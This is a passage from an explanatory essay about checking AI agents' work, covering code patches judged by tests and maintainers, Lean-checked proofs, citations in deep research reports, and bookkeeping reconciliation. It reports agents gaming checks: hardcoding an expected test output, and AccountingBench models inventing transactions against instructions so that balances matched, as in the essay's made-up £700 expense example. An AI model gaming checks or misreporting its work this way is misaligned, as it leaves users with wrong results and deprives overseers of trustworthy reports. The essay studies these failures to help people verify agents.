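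Maintainers' judgement varies too, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. METR used that figure as its baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Adjusted for noise in their decisions, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the rate at which patches passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. According to METR, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, even with the adjustment.

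Their reasons fell into three main groups. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs, some broke other parts of the program, and some were badly written by the project's standards, for example wordy or inconsistent with its conventions. Patches in the first group didn't meet the request, while those in the other two failed conditions that the person who reported the problem never stated.

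Some rejections would not matter to every user. A shop owner who needs a program once may not care whether the code is tidy, but tidiness matters in a project that other people will maintain for years. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 4 Opus got few more patches accepted than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures shifted from failing the tests to only being badly written. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

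METR interprets the gap cautiously because the agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after comments, and better prompting might well solve many of the style problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which they would normally require, and this favoured the agents. Acceptance seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence because the difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when only the leading model of each period is counted. The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since.

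An earlier METR comparison was much smaller, with 18 tasks, one model and METR's own staff as reviewers. Its tasks were also far harder, with human solutions changing over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the results aren't directly comparable. METR connects the later result with its finding that experienced open-source developers in early 2025 worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. That slowdown was surprising because the best models at the time could complete 40 to 52% of the benchmark's problems without help. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

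### When the test is wrong

Tests can also reject correct work. A test might require a function name or the exact wording of an error message that the problem description doesn't specify, so an agent that solves the problem another way fails.

Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. That estimate now looks too low. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that models often failed. According to later accounts by Epoch AI (September 2026) and The Decoder, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every problem outside the audit is sound. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a model might pass partly because it remembers the published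 fix. Epoch AI has since rated the benchmark "Flawed".

In METR's study, maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, but the two can both be true. A test that would reject some correct solutions does no harm when the agent's patch is wrong anyway, and OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to occur.

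When a test rejects a correct program, the user at least learns that something needs attention, though they may spend an afternoon looking for a bug that isn't there. The user gets no such warning when a wrong program passes. How often wrong programs pass depends on the agent as well as the tests. The table assumes a set of tests that accepts 95% of correct programs and catches 70% of wrong ones.

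| Share of the agent's programs that are correct | Share that pass the tests | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 3% |
| 60% | 69% | 17% |
| 30% | 49.5% | 42% |

With these invented but plausible numbers, one in thirty programs that pass the tests is wrong when a strong agent wrote them, and more than two in five are wrong when a weak agent wrote them and the tests are the same. A pass is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how good the agent is at that kind of task, which users who rely on the tests often lack.

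### Tests as the agent's target

The tests described so far are run after the agent has finished, but in practice agents usually run them while they work and keep changing the program until it passes. This makes the agents more useful and also changes what passing the tests means.

Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being right and passing the tests, a 10% chance of being wrong but passing, and a 60% chance of being wrong and failing. If the agent makes one attempt, it has a 40% chance of passing, and a quarter of passing programs are wrong. If the agent starts afresh until a program passes, every result passes, but a quarter are still wrong. The user's chance of receiving a wrong program that passes the tests therefore rises from 10% to 25%.

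The tests become less useful when the agent uses each failure to work out which output will pass. A failed test often shows the expected answer, such as "expected 180, got 200". The agent can use this to correct the discount rule, or it can add a line that returns 180 whenever the order is £200. Either change passes the test. If the shortcut is easier to find, it will make up a growing share of passing programs, and training that rewards passing tests can teach a model to prefer it.

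Any measure that an agent works towards has this weakness. Jarmak gives the example of a system that searches a large codebase for the files relevant to a problem. If its score is the share of relevant files it finds, it can get a perfect score by returning every file. Jarmak also describes a more gradual version, in which the score and the real quality rise together until quality peaks and the score keeps climbing. Someone who sees only the score can't tell when that happens.

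METR's review found that some patches to real software passed every test in the benchmark, but maintainers rejected them because they didn't fix the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much higher pass rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more rejections of this kind. METR doesn't claim that the models were trying to satisfy the tests instead of solving the problem, and an honest but failed attempt can also pass weak tests. In both cases, the person who delegated the work receives a patch that passes the tests but doesn't fix the problem.

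### A record in a database

Some agents make a booking by sending a request directly to a company's software instead of using its website. Zhu and Cai point out that such a request specifies the operation and its details, so the company's system can confirm who is asking, reject an invalid request, record a valid one and return the result in a fixed format. This leaves a clear entry to look up. They also warn that a correct-looking request is weak evidence that the task succeeded, because an agent can send exactly the request a test checks for even if the user didn't authorise it or the final state isn't what the user wanted.

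A check that only confirms a reservation exists will miss a duplicate. Suppose an airline creates a reservation for an agent, but the connection drops before the agent receives the reply. The agent tries again, and the traveller now has two reservations. Jarmak's remedy is for the agent's software to record a unique identifier before sending the request and reuse it for any retry, so that the airline's system can recognise the repeat and return the original reservation. If the airline doesn't support this, somebody has to count the bookings.

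A state check can also pass an agent that did nothing. Engineers often test customer-service agents by comparing the final database with the one a correct agent would leave. In some tasks the correct agent changes nothing, for example when a customer demands a refund that the fare rules forbid, so an agent that crashed before reading the request would pass too. If 10 of 50 test tasks are like this, an agent that never acts scores 20%. Engineers can measure this score by running an agent that does nothing, and they can also check whether the customer received an explanation.

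The same problem arises outside tests. If a user asks an agent to cancel a subscription and then finds no active subscription, they may conclude that the agent cancelled it, even though it had already expired. To tell whether the agent made a change, the user has to know the state before the agent started.

A record also shows a booking only as it stood at the moment of the check. An airline may hold a reservation before issuing a ticket, and an unticketed reservation can lapse, so a traveller who sees the booking on Monday may find it gone on Wednesday. As with the flight to Tokyo, no entry in the airline's database shows whether a better flight was on sale.

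### What a proof assistant checks

In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A mathematician has to follow the whole argument, often in a narrow specialism, and very few people may be able to do so.

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, removes much of this work. An author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows. Anyone with the files can run the check again without understanding the proof. A checked proof about all whole numbers covers every one of them, which no set of tests can do.

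In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems, all with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no instance of "sorry", the word Lean authors use to mark a step they haven't proved. Lean lets authors build on these steps, so a reader has to know that none remain before treating a proof as complete.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that Lean guarantees the statement as written, but a person still has to read it and decide whether it expresses the intended conjecture. This is hard because small differences in a definition can change the meaning. In Lean's arithmetic for natural numbers, 3 minus 5 is 0, because there are no negative natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in Lean. A statement can also be true only because nothing fits its description. "Every even prime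 number greater than 10 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, since there are no even primes greater than 10.

A Lean proof can also differ from the proof in the paper that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So the theorem may well be correct, but mathematicians who read the paper to learn why it is true are studying an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

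### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI says that "many" of the proofs come with Lean versions and promises to add more, whereas in August every result had one.

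Reports differ on how much of the release was checked in Lean. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), published two days after the release, gives 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about 50% were published without full verification. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cited the repository's figure of about 42% of the main results. The 22% and 42% figures may differ partly because OpenAI added proofs later and partly because one counts manuscripts and the other counts main results. By either count, most of the results had no machine check.

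A complete Lean proof lets a specialist concentrate on whether the definitions and the statement are the right ones, instead of going through the whole argument. The definitions and the statement may take up a small part of the paper.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts a day after their release. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. Lean catches this kind of error because a later step no longer follows. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

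Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If OpenAI's audit found them in less than 24 hours, it could presumably have found them before publication. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

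Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but mathematicians had not read all the manuscripts, so the true error rate could be higher. The index of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called even going through the abstracts overwhelming. If one specialist needed a week to check each of the 372 groups, the whole release would take more than seven years of work. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean check.

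Some of the manuscripts are hard to check because they are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Others were more positive. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the release marked the start of a new era in mathematics.

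Lean can check whether a result is true, but not whether it is worth having. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. This is one expert's opinion of a small part of the release, but forming it required expertise.

Knowing which problems the model failed to solve would also help readers judge the published results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, so the published results cover fewer than one in ten. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved ones too. For the manuscripts without Lean proofs, it would help to know how often the model wrote a convincing proof that turned out to be wrong, and how OpenAI recognised the error. As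 the table of test results shows, the same check gives much less assurance when most of the attempts being checked are wrong.

Outsiders have not been able to check one later result. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

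## Research reports: many claims, and omissions nobody sees

Research reports have no equivalent of Lean. A deep research agent searches many sources and returns a long report with citations. Each citation only shows where the agent claims to have found something. Somebody still has to open the page and decide whether it supports the claim, and one report may contain hundreds of claims. The report can look checked anyway, because almost every number has a link.

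Suppose a housing charity asks an agent whether to replace the gas boilers in its 40 flats with heat pumps. The agent returns a thirty-page report recommending the change. One sentence cites a field trial in which heat pumps cut heating bills by 20%, and links to it. Before relying on the recommendation, the charity would want to know five things.

| What to find out | In the charity's case | What it takes |
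|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | The link opens a page about the trial | Seconds, and software can do it |
| Does the source support the claim? | The page gives a 20% cut in bills, and not in energy use | Minutes of reading |
| Is the source reliable? | The trial had no funding from a heat pump maker, and other trials agree with it | Reading other sources and knowing the field |
| Does the conclusion follow? | The homes in the trial resemble the charity's flats | Reading many of the sources together |
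| What did the agent leave out? | Nobody has published a trial in older flats with worse results | A new search |

Checks further down the table take more work because they require more reading. Comparing a claim with its source means reading one page. Judging the source requires reading other pages on the same subject, and judging the conclusion can require most of the sources in the report. To find omissions, the charity has to look at sources the report doesn't mention.

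### Links that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the links in AI-written answers open. When a page failed to load, their program looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If it found none, they counted the link as one that had probably never existed.

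Google's deep research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave about 113 links per report. Of these, 18.5% didn't open. Some of the dead links had probably never existed, and these made up 13.3% of all links, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent gave about 41 links per report. About 10% didn't open, but most of those led to real pages that had since gone offline. Of all its links, 3.5% had probably never existed, or one or two per report.

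Together, the two agents invented links about twice as often as chatbots with search (10.7% against 4.8%). But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight chatbots. The difference therefore has more to do with one product than with deep research agents in general. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that refuse automated visitors. But the rates could also be too high, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that it never saved counts as invented.

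Dead links are the easiest fault to fix. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool for testing their own links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. But when an agent replaces a dead link with a live one on the same topic, the new page may not support the claim.

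### Claims that the source doesn't support

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the bank JPMorganChase, compared agents with professional investment analysts. Four agents wrote reports on 25 large American companies. One language model then listed the claims in each report, and another compared each claim with the page it cited.

They also reproduce scores from DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. The table shows the benchmark's citation scores next to the results for the finance reports.

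| Agent | DeepResearch Bench: citation accuracy | Finance reports: source supports the claim | Claim not in the source | Source too vague, changeable or inaccessible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 83.6% | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

OpenAI's agent had the lowest citation score on the general benchmark and the highest on the finance reports, so a score from one kind of report is a poor guide to another. The table can't show which agent cites better overall, because the tasks and the checking methods differ.

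In the finance reports, every agent's numerical claims were supported by their cited sources less often than its other claims were. For Perplexity, the sources supported 73.7% of numerical claims and 88.7% of the others. This matters because an investor is likely to act on the numbers. A claim that is missing from its cited source may still be true, since the agent may have found it elsewhere and attached the wrong link, but the reader can't tell without looking further.

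A report's apparent quality is a weak guide to how well its citations support its claims. Haque and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the reports on coverage, coherence, assumptions and depth, after finding that it matched experts' judgements in 80% of comparisons. Gemini's reports got the best overall grade of the four agents, but the cited sources did not support about three in ten of their claims.

Newer systems have replaced all four agents. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents on 40 tasks. An AI judge scored the evidence in each report from 0 to 100, using criteria that people had reviewed. OpenAI's agent, now running on GPT-6, scored 86, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 77 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70. Google's agent, on Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 46, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came last with 40.

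These scores are not percentages of supported claims, so they can't show whether citations have become more accurate since 2025. They are also rough. When people compared the evidence in 80 pairs of reports, the judge agreed with them on only 47 pairs, compared with 69 for overall preference.

Checks of this kind usually start from the citations, but many claims have none. *DEER* (Han, Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of a report on solar panels. One sentence cites a source for the efficiency of a type of solar cell. The next explains that efficiency without a citation, though the same source may support it. A later sentence claims that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. Nothing in the report supports this claim, and a reader who only follows links would not check it.

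### Sources and conclusions

A claim can match its source and still be wrong, because the source is out of date, disputed or one-sided. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro et al., 2026) therefore argues that a checker has to compare a claim with the wider scientific literature as well as the cited page. Agents can't be relied on to do this themselves. In simulations in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026), an average of 54.7% of reports adopted the conclusion of a false document when one credible-looking example was among the agent's sources, compared with none when it was absent.

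Mistakes also enter when an agent combines sources. Many deep research systems use several agents, some to search, some to take notes and one to assemble the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced mistakes through three open-source systems of this kind. In the steps that condensed one document at a time, 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled passages contained a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, summaries that combined all the documents from a search had mistakes in 62.0% of sampled sentences.

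Some of these mistakes were missing citations, not false statements. Of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% came from the agent that assembles the report, and about 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its material didn't support. The automatic method used to produce these figures agreed with human reviewers on 76% of 50 sentences, so the figures are approximate. They suggest that readers should check sentences that combine several sources most carefully, though these are also the slowest to check. For example, if the charity's report combines the 20% saving from one source with the heat demand of a typical flat from another, neither source contains the result.

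Users can check some conclusions by waiting, since an investment report's revenue forecasts and share recommendations will turn out right or wrong within months. In the finance study, the agents' revenue forecasts were off by about 19% to 25% on average, against about 11% for analysts at one of the two firms. OpenAI's share recommendations pointed in the right direction 77% of the time after six months, compared with 53% for the analysts', but at three months the two were almost level. The agents wrote their reports after the analysts had published, with instructions to use only earlier sources. The researchers confirmed that the citations followed this rule, but an agent could have read later news without citing it.

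### What the agent left out

Suppose a trial in older flats found that heat pumps raised heating bills, and the agent missed it. The charity's report would read the same if that trial had never taken place. The omission makes no sentence false and breaks no link, so checking every claim would not reveal it.

Readers can notice some omissions. If the charity asked about installation costs and the report has no figures for them, the charity can see the gap. An engineer who knows about the missing trial would also notice that omission, but people usually ask for a report because they don't know the field.

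A second report on the same question can show what the first one lacks. Wu and colleagues describe two reports on Japan's market for elderly consumers up to 2050. One estimated total demand under several scenarios and showed how much the forecast depended on its assumptions. The other examined groups of consumers, such as older people living alone who may need home care. Both answered the question, and someone who read only one would have had little reason to notice that the other's analysis was missing.

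Two searches also give a rough estimate of how many studies both missed. If one agent finds 30 relevant studies, another finds 24, and 18 appear in both lists, then the second agent found 60% of the first agent's studies. If it also found 60% of all relevant studies, its 24 imply a total of 40. The two lists contain 36 different studies, so about four are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Two agents that use the same search engine will tend to miss the same studies, so the true number missing would be higher.

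Testing for omissions properly takes an expert who decides in advance what a good report should contain. For each of the 50 tasks in their benchmark, Han and colleagues had one specialist list the required content and a second specialist review the list. A charity that needs a report on heat pumps is unlikely to know enough to write such a list.

### Two hundred claims at three minutes each

Opening a link, finding the passage and comparing it with the claim takes about three minutes. At that rate, checking all 200 claims in a report would take about ten hours.

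Whether ten hours of checking is worthwhile depends on how long the research would have taken by hand. If an officer at the charity would have needed two weeks, the agent still saves most of that time, but if the officer would have needed a day, checking takes longer than doing the research by hand.

The ten hours of checking cover only whether the sources support the claims, not whether the sources are reliable, whether the conclusion follows or what is missing. The officer will also miss some errors. If 30 of the 200 claims lack support and the officer catches 80% of them, six unsupported claims remain, and the officer doesn't know which they are.

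Three minutes is also optimistic for difficult claims. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work to check 944 claims from 20 research reports for their DeepFact benchmark, or at least 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, 200 claims would take about 85 hours. Ordinary claims should take less time, because the researchers chose important and risky claims and checked many of them several times.

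### How well experts check

In the same study, Huang and colleagues tested how reliably experts check claims. PhD-level specialists proposed research questions from fields in which they had published. Deep research systems wrote reports on the questions, and each specialist checked the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the others. Most of these contained a planted error, such as a misattributed source or a conclusion that went further than the evidence. The specialists knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

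Working without help, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Of the 143, 120 contained planted errors and 23 were sound, so someone who rejected every claim unread would have scored 84%. The specialists caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors (53% to 73%), depending on how many of the sound claims they accepted.

The specialists then saw an AI checker's verdict on each claim, with its evidence, and could change their own. With the first checker, their accuracy rose to 80.4%, although the checker alone was right on only about 73%. In the 23 cases where they had been right and the checker was wrong, they kept their verdict 19 times. But on the 16 claims where both had been wrong, the specialists never corrected the mistake. After two more rounds with stronger checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%.

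Some of this gain may come from looking at the same claims again, because the study had no group that took a second look without AI help. The hidden claims also contained far more errors than real reports do. Excluding the planted errors, 27.0% of the test set's claims were unsupported, and even that rate is for claims chosen as risky.

The specialists were checking work in their own fields, and they had time, pay and a warning that some claims were false. A housing officer reading about heat pumps has none of these advantages and will probably catch fewer errors. The specialists also judged only the claims they were given, so the results don't show how well they would have spotted omissions.

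### Who would accept a review unchecked

Skill at checking reports matters only if someone checks them. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) studied CoSLR, an AI system that helps write systematic literature reviews, which are surveys of research that follow documented rules for finding and selecting studies. CoSLR stops at set points and continues only when the researcher approves its work so far.

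After about 15 minutes with the system, 63 students, researchers and industry professionals rated how much they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. On a scale from 1 to 5, 22 (34.9%) answered 4 or 5, 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of participants would accept the AI's review without checking it.

Participants rated their trust after a short trial, and none completed a real review. Someone who rates their trust at 4 might still check before publishing under their own name. Most participants came from software engineering, and the researchers recruited them through convenient channels such as LinkedIn, so the proportion may not hold for other groups. The study took place in October and November 2025 and had no comparison group. People who expected the system to save more time also tended to trust it more,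 but since no one had finished a review, both answers may reflect general enthusiasm for AI.

A researcher can pass one of CoSLR's checkpoints with a single confirmation, so an approval doesn't show that anyone has read the sources.

### When the agent did the research itself

Some agents also run experiments and write up the results. Readers can't check the main finding of such a paper by following a link to an outside source, because the agent produced the finding itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems, often called AI scientists, and records what each one makes available to readers who want to check its claims.

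Of 24 systems that can be run, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) or logs needed to repeat a run. With the code alone, a reader can run the experiment again, but if the result differs, they can't tell whether the original was luck, an error or the best of many attempts. Only 38% report any method of checking that a finding is new.

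The sample is small and consists mainly of systems for computing research. The figure for novelty checks is also less certain than the one for released materials, because the survey's two coders agreed about it less often. ChemCrow, an older chemistry agent in the survey, shows why self-assessment isn't enough. Its developers found that GPT-4, as an evaluator, couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

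### Checking only the claims that carry the decision

Few users need all 200 claims to be right. The charity's decision may depend on eight of them, such as the cost of installation, the size of the grant, the price of electricity and whether the flats have enough insulation. Even at 25 minutes each, checking those eight takes about three hours and twenty minutes, a third of the time needed for a quick check of the whole report. DeepFact's researchers similarly directed their experts to important and risky claims.

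Those few checks are worth making even when the agent is fairly accurate. If each of the eight claims independently has a 90% chance of being right, all eight will be right only about 43% of the time.

The approach works when the user can identify and judge the claims that matter, and nobody will rely on the rest. It also helps if the user treats the report as a reading list and reads the main sources, because reading them will reveal some errors.

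Omissions remain a problem, but they should be judged against what the user would have missed by searching without the agent. The charity can reduce the risk by searching only for evidence against the recommendation, such as heat pump trials that went badly in old buildings, which is much less work than repeating the agent's whole search. If the charity can try heat pumps in two flats before replacing all 40 boilers, a missed study will also do less harm.

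Checking only some of a report's claims is much less effective when the conclusion depends on the evidence as a whole. A statement that no trial has found a safety problem may be the most important sentence in a report, but no single source can confirm it, and one overlooked trial can make it false. Partial checking is also less effective for someone who publishes a report with 200 claims, because they can't know which ones a reader will rely on.

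## Reconciled accounts: totals that agree while entries are wrong

A set of accounts looks easier to check than a research report because bookkeeping has a built-in test. Reconciliation compares two records of the same money, such as a shop's own books and its bank statement. If both show £1,520 in the account on 31 March, they reconcile. An owner who asks an agent to reconcile the books can see at a glance whether the two totals match.

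Totals can differ for innocent reasons. A cheque that the shop sends on 30 March goes into its books at once but may take days to reach the bank, and the bank may have charged a fee that nobody has entered. The bookkeeper has to explain each difference and add a correcting entry where the books are wrong. Accountants call an entry a "plug" if someone adds it only to close the gap, with no transaction behind it. People have long plugged trivial differences when finding the cause would cost more than the error, but an agent can plug a difference of any size in a second.

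### Five bank lines

Suppose the shop starts March with £1,000 in the bank. The bank statement has five lines for the month, and an agent keeps the books.

| Date | Bank statement | Agent's books | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Card sales, +£2,400 | Sales, +£2,460 | Sales of £2,460, less a £60 card fee |
| 7 March | Rent, −£900 | Rent, −£900 | As entered |
| 12 March | Supplier, −£640 | Supplies, −£640 | As entered |
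| 14 March | Supplier, −£640 | No entry | The shop paid the same invoice twice |
| 28 March | Transfer in, +£300 | Sales, +£300 | The owner put in some savings |
| 31 March | No line | Sundry expenses, −£700 | Nothing |
| **Closing balance** | **£1,520** | **£1,520** | |

Before the last entry, the agent's books showed £2,220, which was £700 more than the bank balance. The agent closed the gap by recording a made-up expense. The totals now agree, and the owner sees a profit of £520 for the month. The true profit is £860, and the supplier owes the shop £640 that nobody will claim.

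Comparing the two records line by line would reveal more than comparing the totals. Lessons by PyStatsV1 on checking business data show how software can do this. The software matches each bank line to an entry by transaction number, or by amount, date and description when there is no number, and lists whatever it can't match. For the shop, the list would contain the second supplier payment, the card sales and the £700 expense. The £300 transfer would match, because the entry's only error is that it counts the owner's savings as sales.

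### Errors that a trial balance does not reveal

Bookkeepers have another test, the trial balance. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction is recorded as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. When the shop pays £900 in rent, the bookkeeper debits the rent account and credits the bank account by that amount. A trial balance lists the balance of every account, and the total debits should equal the total credits.

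A trial balance catches an entry that lacks one side or has different amounts on its two sides. But accounting software usually won't save such an entry, so an agent working in the software will produce a trial balance that agrees whatever it enters. The invented £700 expense passes because it has a debit and an equal credit. None of the errors below would stop a trial balance from agreeing, and the bank balance reveals only some of them.

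| Error | Example | Does the bank balance reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing payment | The second supplier payment has no entry | Yes, unless someone plugs the gap |
| Missing bill | The shop has used £200 of electricity and not yet paid for it | No, because no money has moved |
| Wrong account | The owner's savings are in sales | No |
| Wrong amount on both sides | A £640 payment is in the books as £460 | Yes, unless someone plugs the gap |
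| Offsetting errors | One payment is £50 too high and another £50 too low | No |

### A year of one company's books

In July 2025 the research team Penrose published AccountingBench, a test of whether AI models could keep a real software company's books for a year. The company had millions of dollars in revenue, and Penrose compared the models' balances with a certified accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

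The models sometimes entered transactions before understanding the source data, and then struggled to correct the entries. Each month starts from the previous month's closing balances, so uncorrected errors carry forward. An owner who had an accountant review only the first month would have found little wrong.

The models had passed the benchmark's reconciliation checks along the way. A Hacker News discussion of the results, copied on frontpage, quotes Penrose's explanation that a model could pass a check by making up transactions, or using unrelated ones, until the numbers added up. Penrose's instructions had explicitly forbidden this. As with coding agents that write a program to fit its tests, the model had to pass the check to finish its task.

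AccountingBench covered a single company, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Results can also be much better when an accountant stays involved. Public Accountant describes a study by Stanford and MIT researchers in which accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools closed the month 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality.

### Newer models on month-end work

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine 2026 models on 160 tasks from the month-end work of ten invented companies. Experienced accountants wrote the tasks and about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met an average of 56.4% of the criteria across all tasks and 59.4% in the 61 reconciliation tasks.

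Each model tried every task eight times. The most successful, Muse Spark 1.1, got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks (about four) completely right all eight times. On 58% of the tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer.

These figures probably understate how well the models handle ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose sets of tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly. The companies that built the benchmark, Mercor and Ramp, also have an interest in the subject, and Ramp has its own accounting agent. The tasks are separate, so the benchmark doesn't measure how errors build up over a year.

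One of the practice tasks resembles the shop's problem. When a law firm pays costs for a client's case and expects to get the money back, its books should show those costs as an asset. Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile two records of these costs. Both showed $0.00, and the model reported that they agreed and that the firm's books needed no change in dollar amounts. But the firm had entered $23,500 it paid to contract lawyers as an ordinary expense, so the money was missing from both records.

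The model found the lawyers' bills but didn't open the document that allowed the firm to recover the cost. It still met 11 of the 24 criteria, partly by correcting $2,950 in mislabeled items. Its reply had several other totals that did agree, and would have looked thorough to a partner at the firm.

The researchers classified 74 failures by the three leading models. None came from misusing a tool, and between 59% and 79% of each model's failures were errors of reasoning. For example, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and so released $15,000 that the donor had restricted, an error that comparing totals would not catch.

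Companies that sell accounting software report higher scores on their own tests. DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) claims over 90% accuracy on structured tasks and 50% to 62% on complex workflows. Digits reports 87% for the best general-purpose model with extra context. Both companies benefit if customers decide that a general model needs special software around it. Their scores are also weak evidence of how well an agent would keep a full year of books. According to DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* (2026), its benchmark consists of 101 questions, whereas an agent's earlier mistakes in a ledger affect its later work.

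### The reported balance sheet and the entries behind it

A balance sheet lists what a business owns and owes. It follows from the entries in the books, so anyone with the entries can recalculate it and compare. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) did this for six models. Each model received sets of invented business documents, such as invoices, contracts and bank statements, and had to write the entries, cite the documents behind each one, and report the final balance sheet. An ordinary bookkeeping program then calculated the balance sheet from the model's entries.

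DeepSeek Chat reported a correct balance sheet for 6.7% of the sets, but its entries produced a correct one for 47.3%. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points between these two scores. GPT-5 had the highest score for reported balance sheets, at 46.5%, and almost no gap, as its entries produced a correct one for 46.3% of the sets.

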